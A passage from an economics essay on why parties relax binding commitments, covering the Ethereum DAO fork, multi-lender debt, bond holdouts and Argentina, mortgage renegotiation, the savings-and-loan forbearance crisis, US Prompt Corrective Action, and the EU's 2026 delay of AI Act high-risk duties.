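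Some miners refused. According to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, a page about the first block after the split, they objected that the fault lay in the DAO, not in Ethereum. Fortune reported that critics also saw a conflict of interest because some influential supporters of the fork had invested in the DAO. The minority kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic and wrote in a declaration of independence that "the blockchain represents absolute truth". The thief kept the ether on that ledger. By early September, Fortune valued all Ethereum Classic tokens at $119 million and the thief's share at around $7 million.

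### What two parties cannot undo and a network can

The investors could not have reversed the theft by themselves, even if they had all agreed. They needed the miners, and the miners needed other users to treat the new ledger as the real one. An ordinary employer and worker could never persuade thousands of strangers to rewrite a ledger so that the two of them could share a saving of 75. A program with no way to change it is therefore irrevocable for them, although they can still make side agreements.

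The fork also overrode the contract rather than renegotiating it in the strict sense, because the thief never agreed to the change. Hobbes thought that an obligation stays in force if even one party refuses to end it. On Ethereum, the people who refused the fork could keep the obligation in force only on their own copy of the ledger, which was worth much less than the other.

Blockchain contracts are therefore most secure when few people care about them. A large enough loss gives many people, including those who maintain the ledger, the same reason to change it. But the fork does not show that they will always do so, because many users had a direct stake in the DAO and the waiting period gave them five weeks to organise.

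### Mistakes and the people who can fix them

The DAO's investors would have welcomed a way to stop and repair their program. Brzustowski and colleagues observe that bugs, new kinds of attack and changes in the law give people reasons to keep some control. They cite a press report that 12 of the 15 most popular financial services run by smart contracts had "admin keys", which let the issuer intervene. Other programs have an emergency stop, or a component that the operators can replace with new code.

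*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) separates strong smart contracts from weak ones by how hard they are to revoke or change. Whether a weak one binds the parties depends on who holds the key that can change it. If the employer holds it, the employer can change the terms without the worker's consent. If both must use it together, they can renegotiate as easily as they could on paper. If a third party holds it, they again need someone who will refuse a profitable request, as Schelling's buyer did.

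Some services spread control among several key holders or put changes to a vote. Others use a timelock, which delays an approved change so that users who dislike it can withdraw their money first. Attar and colleagues, citing Ethereum's own guide, note the drawback that the delay also applies to urgent repairs. A timelock would not stop an employer and worker who both want the change, since neither has any reason to leave.

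In the DAO's case, a delay was useful because it held up the thief. If the thief had withdrawn the ether on the first day and sold it, the network would probably have had to take it back from good-faith buyers, and far fewer users might have voted for the fork.

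## Debts owed to many lenders

An employer and a worker who want to bind themselves have to find third parties whose consent would be hard to buy. When a company borrows from many lenders, the lenders themselves fill this role. If the company later wants to pay less than it promised, it needs their agreement, which is harder to get the more of them there are.

### A lender who keeps paying

Suppose a bank lends 100 to a project that should take a year. At the end of the year the project is half finished and has earned nothing. A second loan of 100 would complete it, and the bank could expect to recover 120 after the cost of supervising the work. The first 100 is gone whatever the bank does, so lending again cuts its loss from 100 to 80, even though nobody would knowingly lend 200 at the start to get back 120. The borrower also wants to continue.

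A borrower who foresees this can take on a project that is bound to run late. The economist János Kornai called this problem the soft budget constraint when writing about socialist economies, where firms paid little attention to profit because they knew the state would cover their losses. Most explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) argued that a lender who cares only about profit can face the same problem.

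A clause forbidding a second loan would not help, because both sides would want to drop it. Threatening borrowers with jail may not work either, because the bank could need them to finish the project. A lender who also cares about the borrower is even more willing to lend again. If a second loan of 100 would bring back only 90, a bank would refuse to make it, but a government that also counted a benefit of 20 to the project's manager would lend.

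### Splitting the loan between two banks

In Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy, the first lender has run out of money, so the borrower must turn to a second bank, which knows less about the project.

For example, suppose a finished late project sells for either 250 or nothing. The chance of a sale is 60 per cent if the first bank supervises the work closely, which costs it 30, and 30 per cent if it doesn't. Close supervision therefore raises the average sale price by 75, which is more than it costs, so a bank that will receive the whole price supervises closely. It expects 150 from the sale, or 120 after the cost of supervision, so it makes the second loan.

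A second bank cannot see how closely the first has supervised. If it assumes close supervision, it will ask for about 167 of the sale price, because a 60 per cent chance of 167 is worth 100. That leaves the first bank with 83. Close supervision is now worth only 25 to the first bank, less than the 30 it costs, so the first bank won't supervise closely. The second bank can work this out and refuses to lend, because without close supervision it would need 333 from a sale that brings in 250 at most.

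Borrowers with late projects then have no reason to apply, provided they lose something when a project stops halfway. Suppose three-quarters of applicants have good projects, which finish on time and return 130. A bank that can refinance makes 30 on each good project and loses 80 on each late one, so it averages a profit of 2.50 per applicant. If it cannot refinance, only borrowers with good projects apply, and its profit is 22.50 for each applicant in the original pool.

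The second bank refuses because it lacks information, much as an employer who didn't know whether a worker had made an effort would hesitate to offer a flat wage. No one is holding out for a better price. Dewatripont and Maskin mention the difficulty of getting many lenders to agree only as another way to reach the same result. They also point out that available cash matters more than a bank's size. A large bank that has lent out all its money may be as firm as a small one, while a government that can print money can always refinance.

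The same firmness can prevent good projects that take time. Suppose capable borrowers could also choose a two-year project that returns 300. After one year, lenders cannot tell it from a bad project that is running late. If small banks assume that every unfinished project is bad, they will refuse to refinance any. Capable borrowers therefore choose one-year projects, so the only unfinished projects are bad and the banks' assumption proves correct.

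Large banks could support a better outcome. With the figures above, lending to everyone would leave a surplus of about 44 per applicant after losses on bad projects, if every capable borrower chose the two-year project. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on long relationships with banks, seemed less focused on quick returns than American and British ones. They called their model highly stylised, and such a broad contrast has many other possible explanations.

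### Choosing the number of lenders

A company can also choose in advance how hard its debt will be to renegotiate. Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, found that a debt structure that makes renegotiation inefficient deters default, but is a drawback when the company defaults for reasons its manager cannot control.

Suppose a company's machines are worth 120 to it and nothing as scrap. Its lenders can seize them if it doesn't pay, but they cannot prove in court how much cash it has, so a company with plenty of cash can claim to have little and try to pay less. Assume also that the parties to any deal share its value equally. A single lender can then get 60 for leaving the machines where they are. If two lenders each have a claim on half the machines, and neither half works without the other, a deal needs all three parties. The company then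 keeps 40 and has to pay 80.

Now suppose the company really has no cash. An outside buyer could run the machines just as well, but would have to spend 50 inspecting them first. With one lender, the buyer can expect to keep 60 of the 120, so the sale goes ahead and the lender gets 60. With two lenders, the buyer would keep only 40, so no buyer comes forward and the machines are scrapped.

| What the lenders collect | One lender | Two lenders |
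|---|---|---|
| The company has cash | 60 | 80 |
| The company has no cash | 60 | 0 |
| Average if it runs out of cash 10% of the time | 60 | 72 |
| Average if it runs out of cash 40% of the time | 60 | 48 |

A company that runs out of cash 10 per cent of the time could borrow 70 from two lenders but not from one. Once the risk passes 25 per cent, two lenders collect less on average than one would. Bolton's later essay in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* (2014) also concludes from the original model that safer firms may prefer debt that is hard to renegotiate, and riskier firms debt that is easy to renegotiate. His work with Xavier Freixas applies this to the choice between bonds and bank loans. Bonds are cheaper but harder to restructure, so safer firms issue bonds, while riskier firms pay more for bank loans that are easier to restructure.

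Companies often use that flexibility. Bolton cites a 2009 study by Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi, who found that borrowers and lenders renegotiate more than 90 per cent of long-term corporate debt before it is due, as the firm's circumstances change. They also found that the original contracts set out in advance who will have the stronger position in different conditions. Most of these changes are therefore probably more like the factory on bad ground than the cancelled exam.

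Having several lenders can also strengthen a debt even if none of them refuses to renegotiate, as long as each can collect separately. Von Thadden, Berglöf and Roland (2009), in *The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy*, consider a firm that can promise the full value of its assets to each of two lenders. If the assets are worth 100, the firm can owe each lender 100, and it must pay 200 to keep both from seizing the assets. But such large debts also make the firm more tempted to default on both lenders at once. If it does, their combined claims exceed the value of the assets, and a bankruptcy court has to reduce them.

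### Bonds that need every holder's consent

Oliver Hart, in *Financial Contracting*, points out that a company could require its creditors to decide by majority vote, rather than individually, whether to seize its assets or force it into bankruptcy. For many American corporate bonds, however, the law limits the concessions a majority can make on behalf of all bondholders.

Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act, added in 1939 and now part of the U.S. Code's *Directions and waivers by bondholders*, prevents anyone from taking away a bondholder's right to receive principal and interest on the agreed dates, or to sue for them, without that holder's consent. A bond's terms may, however, let holders of 75 per cent of the debt postpone interest for up to three years. Votes from bonds that the company owns or controls do not count. Otherwise a company could buy its own bonds and vote to release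 itself from its obligations, as Hobbes's sovereign can.

A unanimity requirement gives each bondholder a reason to refuse even a good deal. Suppose a company owes 100 to each of ten bondholders. It is worth 700 if it stays in business and 400 if it closes, so closing it would give each bondholder 40. The company offers everyone 65. If nine accept and the tenth insists on 100, the total comes to 685, which the company can still afford, and the holdout does best. But if a second bondholder also insists on 100, the total rises to 720, the company fails and everyone gets 40.

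A company in this position can go into bankruptcy, where a court can impose a plan on the minority once enough creditors have approved it. This takes time and adds legal fees, but it means a bondholder's refusal need not destroy the company.

More recently, the rule that protected bondholders from companies' excuses for paying less also obstructed a change that nearly everyone needed. Many bonds paid interest linked to LIBOR, a benchmark based on what banks charged each other for loans. LIBOR was being phased out, but some bonds had no workable replacement rate, and there was little hope of getting every holder to agree on one. In 2022, Congress passed a law that supplied a replacement and added an exception to section 316(b), so that the switch would not count as a violation of holders' rights.

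### Argentina and its holdouts

Governments have no bankruptcy court to turn to, so a holdout can block them for much longer. Argentina stopped paying its foreign bonds in December 2001. In 2005 and 2010, it offered to exchange them for new bonds worth roughly a third as much, and holders of about 93 per cent of the debt accepted. The rest refused, including investment funds that had bought old bonds cheaply and hoped to collect in full.

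Argentina tried to convince bondholders that they would gain nothing by waiting. In 2005, its Congress passed a "lock law" that barred the government from making the holdouts another offer. Congress suspended the law to allow the 2010 debt exchange.

In 2012, Judge Thomas Griesa in New York ordered Argentina not to pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid the holdouts what it owed them. Argentina refused to pay the holdouts, and after it lost its appeals in 2014, it defaulted on the new bonds too, so the dispute with the holdouts left creditors who had agreed to take a loss unpaid. A new government settled in 2016. The largest holdouts received about $4.65 billion, roughly 75 per cent of what they claimed, and Argentina's Congress repealed the lock law.

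The case made it harder to persuade bondholders to accept the next country's offer, and it gave governments and investors a reason to strengthen collective action clauses, which let a large majority of holders change a bond's payment terms for everyone. Many earlier clauses required a separate vote on each bond issue, so a fund could block a deal on a small issue by buying just over a quarter of it. In August 2014, during the litigation, the International Capital Market Association published a model clause that allows a single vote across all of a country's issues. If holders of 75 per cent of the total approve, and everyone gets the same choice of terms, the deal binds the rest. To block it, a fund would need to hold more than a quarter of all the country's debt under the clause, which few funds can afford.

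Argentina used collective action clauses in 2020 to restructure about $65 billion of foreign bonds. Holders of about 94 per cent of the bonds agreed, and the clauses extended the deal to 99 per cent.

Easier votes can also release a government that would simply rather not pay. It can ask for relief just as a government that has suffered a disaster can, and the same 75 per cent can approve either request. The holders must judge which kind of government they are dealing with, but if the alternative is years in court, they may grant relief in both cases.

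### American mortgages after 2007

When American house prices fell after 2007, millions of homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. Selling a repossessed house often raises much less than the borrower owes, so a lender can sometimes do better by reducing the payments. Yet lenders seldom did this, and many people blamed securitisation. A bank that securitises mortgages sells them into a pool, and investors buy claims on the pool's income. A company called a servicer collects the payments and deals with borrowers who fall behind.

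Piskorski, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Securitization and distressed loan renegotiation*, compared securitised loans with similar loans that banks had kept, after the borrowers had fallen seriously behind. The bank-held loans were 3 to 7 percentage points less likely to end in foreclosure (13 to 32 per cent in relative terms), and the gap was larger for borrowers with better credit. Banks might have kept the better loans, so Piskorski and colleagues also used a natural experiment in which the difference in ownership seemed unrelated to loan quality, and it confirmed the result.

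They inferred from the foreclosures that banks renegotiated more. Adelino, Gerardi and Willen (2010), in *Why Don't Lenders Renegotiate More Home Mortgages?*, looked for renegotiations directly. Their data, which ran from early 2005 to the third quarter of 2008, did not record when a lender had changed a loan's terms, so they wrote an algorithm to detect changes and checked it on another dataset that did record them. They then followed borrowers for a year after a second missed payment.

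Lenders reduced the payments on fewer than 2 per cent of delinquent loans within a year, while about 30 per cent were in foreclosure. The difference between bank-held and securitised loans was neither large nor statistically significant. Adelino and colleagues got similar results for subprime loans, which made up only 7 per cent of the data but more than 40 per cent of the serious delinquencies. They also doubted that investors had kept servicers from modifying loans. None of the more than 800 lawsuits that investors in subprime mortgages had filed by the end of 2008 challenged a servicer's right to modify a loan.

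They objected to treating the absence of foreclosure as a sign of renegotiation, because most borrowers in their data had neither lost their homes nor paid off their loans when the records ended. About 55 per cent of typical bank-held loans that fell behind were back on schedule within a year, and the rate for comparable securitised loans was about 2 percentage points higher. If securitisation had been blocking many useful deals, they would have expected securitised loans to recover less often.

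Later research has mostly found that securitisation did reduce renegotiation. For example, *Multiple Tranches Information Asymmetry and the Impediments to Mortgage Renegotiation* (2019) found that servicers were more likely to renegotiate delinquent loans in pools with fewer tranches, which are classes of claims with different rights to the pool's income. More tranches usually mean more conflict among investors, so dispersed ownership probably made some difference. But it cannot explain why banks that owned whole loans also renegotiated so few of them.

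Adelino and colleagues suggest that foreclosure was often more profitable for lenders than reducing a borrower's payments. A lender who reduces payments may be giving money away, since more than half of delinquent borrowers recovered without help. Others fall behind again within months of getting help, and if house prices are dropping, the delay means the lender gets less for the house. The lender cannot tell how much help each borrower needs. If some need a 30 per cent cut in their debt and others only 10 per cent, offering everyone 30 per cent may cost the lender more than the extra foreclosures it prevents would. Borrowers who can afford their payments may also stop making them to qualify for help.

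A bank with thousands of borrowers has much the same reason to refuse to renegotiate as Schelling's imagined firm that never releases anyone from a bet. Refusing keeps the threat of foreclosure credible without a second lender, but it also means that some people who have lost their jobs lose their homes, even though they would have kept up smaller payments.

In February 2009, the US government announced a plan to pay servicers for reducing borrowers' payments. Adelino and colleagues think it fell short because the government assumed that the owners of the loans already wanted these deals and that only institutional obstacles prevented them. Later versions of the plan offered more money to the investors who would bear the loss.

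## Regulators and firms that relax a rule together

Forbearance is a regulator's decision not to apply a rule that a firm has breached. A regulator that does this for a struggling bank mostly risks other people's money, whereas a bank that lets a struggling borrower pay less gives up its own. The regulator and the bank can both gain from leniency today while depositors, taxpayers or the public carry the risk.

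The rule is often a minimum level of capital, which is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100, a public insurer guarantees the deposits, and the bank's assets are now worth 90. If the regulator closes the bank now, the insurer loses 10 and the owners get nothing.

If the bank stays open, it can invest the 90 in a venture that is equally likely to end up worth 120 or 40. The venture is worth only 80 on average, but the owners keep 20 if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, so they gain 10 on average. The insurer loses 60 if it fails, or 30 on average, three times the cost of closing the bank at once.

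When a regulator and a weak bank agree to relax a rule, the depositors have no reason to object, since the deposit insurer will repay them either way. The regulator avoids an embarrassing failure, and its head may have left before the losses come due. The taxpayers who back the insurer have no part in the deal. The regulator is supposed to refuse such deals on their behalf, but it offers them little protection if it wants the deal too.

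### American savings and loans

Savings and loan associations, also known as thrifts, took deposits that customers could soon withdraw and lent the money for decades as fixed-rate mortgages. In October 1979, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, committed to bringing down inflation, and interest rates rose sharply. By May 1981, three-month Treasury bills paid 16.30 per cent. Thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages, and together they lost almost $9 billion in 1981 and 1982.

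According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), 415 thrifts with assets of $220 billion were insolvent at the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Thrifts had a separate insurer from banks, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which held only $6.3 billion.

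The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the thrifts, lowered their minimum capital requirement instead of closing them. It cut the requirement from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 4 per cent in November 1980 and to 3 per cent in January 1982.

It also widened the definition of capital. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and list the remaining loss as an asset. Thrifts could count a rise in the value of their own offices as capital. Troubled thrifts could also count certificates that the FSLIC bought from them, usually with promissory notes instead of cash.

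The most generous change applied to takeovers. Suppose a healthy thrift took over one that owed depositors $100,000 and owned a mortgage now worth $80,000. The buyer could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill and, from July 1982, take up to 40 years to write it off. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up about two-thirds of the industry's official capital.

A thrift could therefore lose all its real capital without breaking a rule. So when the Bank Board tried to get tougher in late 1984, it could not act against a thrift until the thrift was insolvent even by the lax official measure.

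### Why both sides preferred to wait

Thomson (1987) describes forbearance as a transfer of wealth from the insurer, and ultimately from taxpayers, to a thrift's shareholders. The paper cites a study that found that thrifts' stock returns rose when the FSLIC was more lenient.

Regulators had their own reasons for forbearance. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, point out that regulators answer to politicians and industry as well as to taxpayers, and may look after their own careers. The thrift industry was unusually close to its supervisors because the thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them. The Reagan administration didn't want to alarm the public by closing many thrifts at once, and it opposed spending cash on the problem. The FSLIC's promissory notes had the advantage of not adding to the federal deficit immediately.

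The FSLIC also could not have paid for mass closures, however much its officials wanted them. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model of late projects, running out of money makes a bank firm because it cannot make a second loan. It makes a deposit insurer soft, because the insurer must repay depositors as soon as it closes a thrift but pays nothing that year if it leaves the thrift open.

Many officials honestly believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Rates fell after 1982, and many thrifts returned to profit in 1983, but insolvent thrifts still held 35 per cent of the industry's assets. DeGennaro and Thomson cite a study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), of 222 thrifts that were insolvent by ordinary accounting standards at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, but only 25 of these had capital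 above 3 per cent of their assets. 80 others were still open and insolvent, and the rest had merged, closed or needed help from the FSLIC.

Regulators were right about interest rates, but taxpayers still lost money. In the meantime, thrifts had gained new lending powers, including the power to lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. The industry's assets grew by 56 per cent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984. Many of these thrifts made a similar choice to the bank with 90 in assets, and this time the losses came from bad property loans.

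Insolvent thrifts offered high interest to attract deposits, so healthy competitors had to pay more too. In Texas, even sound banks paid about half a percentage point more than banks elsewhere.

The industry fought attempts to refill the FSLIC in 1986 and 1987, and Congress gave the fund far too little. In 1989, a new law provided money to close insolvent thrifts and abolished the FSLIC and the Bank Board. The same law phased out the special treatment of goodwill, and many thrifts sued. In 1996, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of three of them. The thrifts could go to court when the government tried to withdraw the concession, but taxpayers had had no similar way to stop it from relaxing the original rule.

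### What the delay cost

GAO put the final cost at about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Econlib gives a later figure of $124 billion for the taxpayers' share, as of the end of 2004.

Subtracting the $25 billion estimate for early 1983 from the final bill would exaggerate the cost of delay. The two figures are in dollars of different years, and some of the thrifts that failed later were still solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist. The $25 billion figure is also a rough guess, based on the assumption that insolvent thrifts owed 10 per cent more than their assets were worth. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, cites the economist Edward Kane's estimate that the shortfall had already reached $100 billion in 1982. If Kane was right, much of the loss occurred before forbearance had time to add to it.

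For a fairer comparison, DeGennaro and Thomson started with the 996 thrifts that did not meet their capital requirements at the end of 1979 and excluded those that closed or merged in 1980, which left 952. They estimated what these thrifts' assets and debts were worth at market interest rates and found that dealing with all of them in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion.

By July 1992, regulators had closed 361 of them as independent thrifts, at a total cost of $49.7 billion. DeGennaro and Thomson discounted this to its 1980 value, $20.3 billion. Delay therefore more than doubled the cost, even without counting the thrifts that failed after a merger or had yet to close. Delay still raised the cost under their most pessimistic assumptions, which put the cost of acting in 1980 at $14.7 billion.

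However, this comparison shows the cost of not acting before interest rates peaked. A regulator who waited until 1982 would have paid much more. Acting in 1980 would also have meant closing, taking over or forcing new capital into 186 thrifts that were still independent in 1992.

Other studies differ on the size of the loss. Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office estimated that delay cost $66 billion in 1990 dollars, but he looked only at thrifts that eventually failed. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that promptly closing insolvent thrifts that later recovered would also have cost money, so his method may overstate the cost of waiting. George Benston and Mike Carhill concluded that forbearance was not particularly costly, but Thomson says most other analyses found that it raised the cost. None of these figures includes the wider waste from building unneeded offices.

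Giving a weak bank time can be sensible if the bank cannot use that time to gamble. Forbearance went better at mutual savings banks, which the FDIC insured, than at the thrifts, though both had lost money on mortgages in the same way. The FDIC had enough money to close the worst savings banks. It let others stay open but limited their growth, and it relied less on accounting tricks. The savings bank failures cost far less than the thrift failures. This comparison comes from the FDIC's own history, but the national commission also credited the restrictions.

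### A rule that tells the regulator when to act

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators had a wide range of penalties but preferred to work with banks informally. GAO judged that regulators could and should have been tougher in 37 cases, and called for "tripwires" that would force them to act.

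Congress adopted the idea later that year. Under a system called Prompt Corrective Action, regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and must take stricter steps as it falls. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds in force at the time:

| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of average total assets |
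|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | Below 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Below 3 |

Tier 1 capital is mainly the owners' money. Risk-weighting counts safe assets for less, so a bank with riskier loans needs more capital. A bank must pass all three tests to reach one of the top two categories, so one with ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 per cent is undercapitalised. The fifth category, critically undercapitalised, covers any bank whose tangible equity is at most 2 per cent of its total assets, whatever its other ratios.

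An undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, and the law restricts its growth. If it becomes significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must also take stronger action, such as making it sell new shares, merge or replace its managers. Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. They aim to close it while it still has some capital, so that the owners bear the loss rather than the insurance fund.

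The law allows exceptions to the deadline. A regulator can take other action if the FDIC agrees that doing so would better protect the insurance fund, but it must put its reasons in writing and reconsider within another 90 days. After roughly nine months, a bank that is still critically undercapitalised must close unless the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. To stay open, it must also have positive net worth, follow an approved plan, be profitable or improving, and be reducing its share of bad loans.

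The exceptions therefore give a veto to the agency whose fund would pay for a mistake. In the 1980s, the thrifts' insurer had been part of the Bank Board and could not have overruled it. (The veto adds little where the FDIC is itself the bank's main regulator, as it is for many banks chartered by states.)

### The next wave of bank failures

The system had its first serious test after 2007. More than 300 banks failed by the end of 2010, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, and by late 2009 the fund had a deficit of more than $20 billion.

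Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. GAO found that 270 of them failed, each at a loss to the fund. Another 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period. The remaining 30 were open and neither undercapitalised nor on the list.

A bank that closes with equity equal to 2 per cent of its assets should cost the insurer nothing. Yet the median loss on the 270 failures was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, and it was slightly higher, at 29.1 per cent, for the 25 banks that failed without entering the system. After allowing for differences in the banks' finances, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the system, but the difference was not statistically significant.

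Regulators do not seem to have been waiving the rules. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) concluded that they had applied Prompt Corrective Action appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited what it could do. A bank's recorded capital falls only when the bank recognises its losses, which can be long after borrowers have stopped paying. At the end of 2007, banks that later failed already had bad loans worth 3.2 per cent of their assets, compared with 1 per cent at healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, and nearly half of the 270 banks failed after being undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

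Regulators usually knew a bank was in trouble well before it failed. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list within two years of failing, typically for about 21 months. The law let regulators act on warning signs such as bad loans but did not require them to. In many cases, they took no enforcement action, or took it only days before the bank failed or hit the capital threshold. The threshold removed much of their discretion, but only when a bank was so close to failing that it was too late to save most of the money.

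GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. An earlier trigger would catch more failing banks, but it would also force some healthy ones to take costly measures they don't need. A threshold for bad loans might also encourage banks to hide them, as the thrifts used goodwill to hide their losses.

GAO's comparison also leaves out some possible benefits. FDIC officials said that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and banks that avoid closure this way do not appear among the failures. The officials also said that the 90-day deadline gives potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. State regulators, who often face heavy pressure to be lenient, found it easier to close a bank when federal law required it.

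Large banks may have less to fear. Some officials told GAO that a big bank short of capital was more likely to get public money or extra time. If the government supplies the missing capital, using money from the taxpayers the system should protect, the bank stays above the thresholds and the deadline never takes effect.

### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk AI

A legislature can also relax a rule before anyone has had to obey it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law on 1 August 2024, requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, check their data for bias and show that the systems are accurate and secure. High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated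 products a year later.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. On 19 November, the Commission proposed a delay. The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package for simplifying digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

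The Commission's main reason was that technical standards were late. A standard tells a company how to meet a general duty, such as which tests would show that a system is accurate enough. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the law. Many countries also had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act or the bodies that would check some systems before sale.

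Under the original proposal, the duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other help were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

More than a hundred civil-society groups, including the network European Digital Rights, objected that the wider package would weaken protections that had taken years to win. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but expressed concern about postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

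The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March and a final position on 16 June. The Council, which represents national governments, approved the law on 29 June. It was published on 24 July, only nine days before the original deadline (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*), and came into force on 27 July. The final version dropped the link to standards and made the two latest dates fixed, which delayed most of the high-risk duties by 16 months and those for products by a year.

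The same law added a ban on "nudification" apps, which create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

### Missing standards or a shared retreat

The postponement resembles the thrift crisis in some ways. Companies save money, officials avoid enforcing a rule before they are ready, and the people at risk, such as job applicants a faulty system might reject, cannot veto the delay. But the postponement could also be a sensible response to new information, like two firms abandoning a factory after learning that the ground can't support it.

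Keeping the date might have brought high costs and little protection. The standards bodies had missed their original 2025 deadline, and Paul, Weiss (2026) report that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when the new law came out in July 2026. A small company could have spent heavily on lawyers and still not known whether the duties applied to it. Without national authorities, enforcement would also have been patchy.

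The delay in standards was foreseeable. The 2024 Act let the Commission write its own specifications if standards did not arrive in time, but according to the new law, these were late too. National governments were responsible for appointing the enforcement authorities, and they also approved the delay in the Council. Unlike the firms with the factory, which discovered something about the ground, some of the parties that asked for more time here were responsible for the preparations.

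The details of the change are better evidence of motive than the stated reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did more than postpone the duties that depended on missing standards, which suggests that the missing standards were not the only problem. For instance, companies used to have to make sure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support such understanding. That duty didn't depend on a missing technical standard. The stated reason for relaxing it was that it was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

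The law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. This change is permanent, though the legislators described it as a clarification. If the old definition covered harmless features, such as those meant only for convenience, the public loses little from the change.

The delay is longer than it looks, because a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The 2024 Act already exempted older systems, and the new law clarifies that the exemption covers later units of the same model. Postponing the date gives companies 16 more months to bring out exempt systems. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could still be rejecting applicants under the old rules years later. The 2024 Act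 set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The exemption may matter less for AI that companies update often, since a significant design change brings the duties into force.

The nudification ban counts against the idea that legislators only wanted weaker rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also warns companies not to mistake the law for a general pause. But the ban was easier to agree to because most companies don't make products that generate nudified images and so weren't affected by it.

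The ban also shows that the EU can apply a new duty quickly without a technical standard. Companies whose image generators could foreseeably produce such material must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, in line with the state of the art, and they had about four months to prepare. The duties for high-risk systems cover many more uses and sometimes require checks by an outside body, so they may need more preparation. But if a general duty backed by guidance was enough for one serious harm, it might have been enough for some of the others.

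On balance, the lack of standards is a credible reason for postponing some of the duties, but it does not explain the whole law. The postponement was much more open than the Bank Board's changes to accounting rules. Legislators voted on it in public, and opponents could see exactly what they were losing. The Act is binding, unlike the voluntary commitments that AI developers have made in the United States, but opponents still could not stop the postponement because the institutions that passed the Act can also amend it.

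The new deadlines will be a better test of why the rule was delayed. If the standards are ready before December 2027 and the duties then apply, the delay will look like a response to a practical problem. If companies and governments ask for more time even though the standards exist, a shared wish to avoid the rule will be the more likely explanation. If the standards are late again, the final law still requires the duties to start, but legislators have already moved a fixed date once for that reason.

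Companies now have to decide how seriously to take the new dates. Those that spent money to be ready for August 2026 paid early for something their competitors could put off. If enough companies decide it is safer to wait, many will be unprepared again in 2027, which will be an argument for another delay. The Commission could weaken that argument by publishing its guidance and specifications well in advance, so that companies could not blame late publication for being unprepared.

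## Climate treaties among many states

No court or regulator can force sovereign states to cut their emissions, so the members of a climate treaty have to punish cheating themselves. Two rival sellers could do this because the victim profited from undercutting the cheater. Cheating on a climate treaty has many victims, and their simplest punishment, polluting more, hurts all of them.

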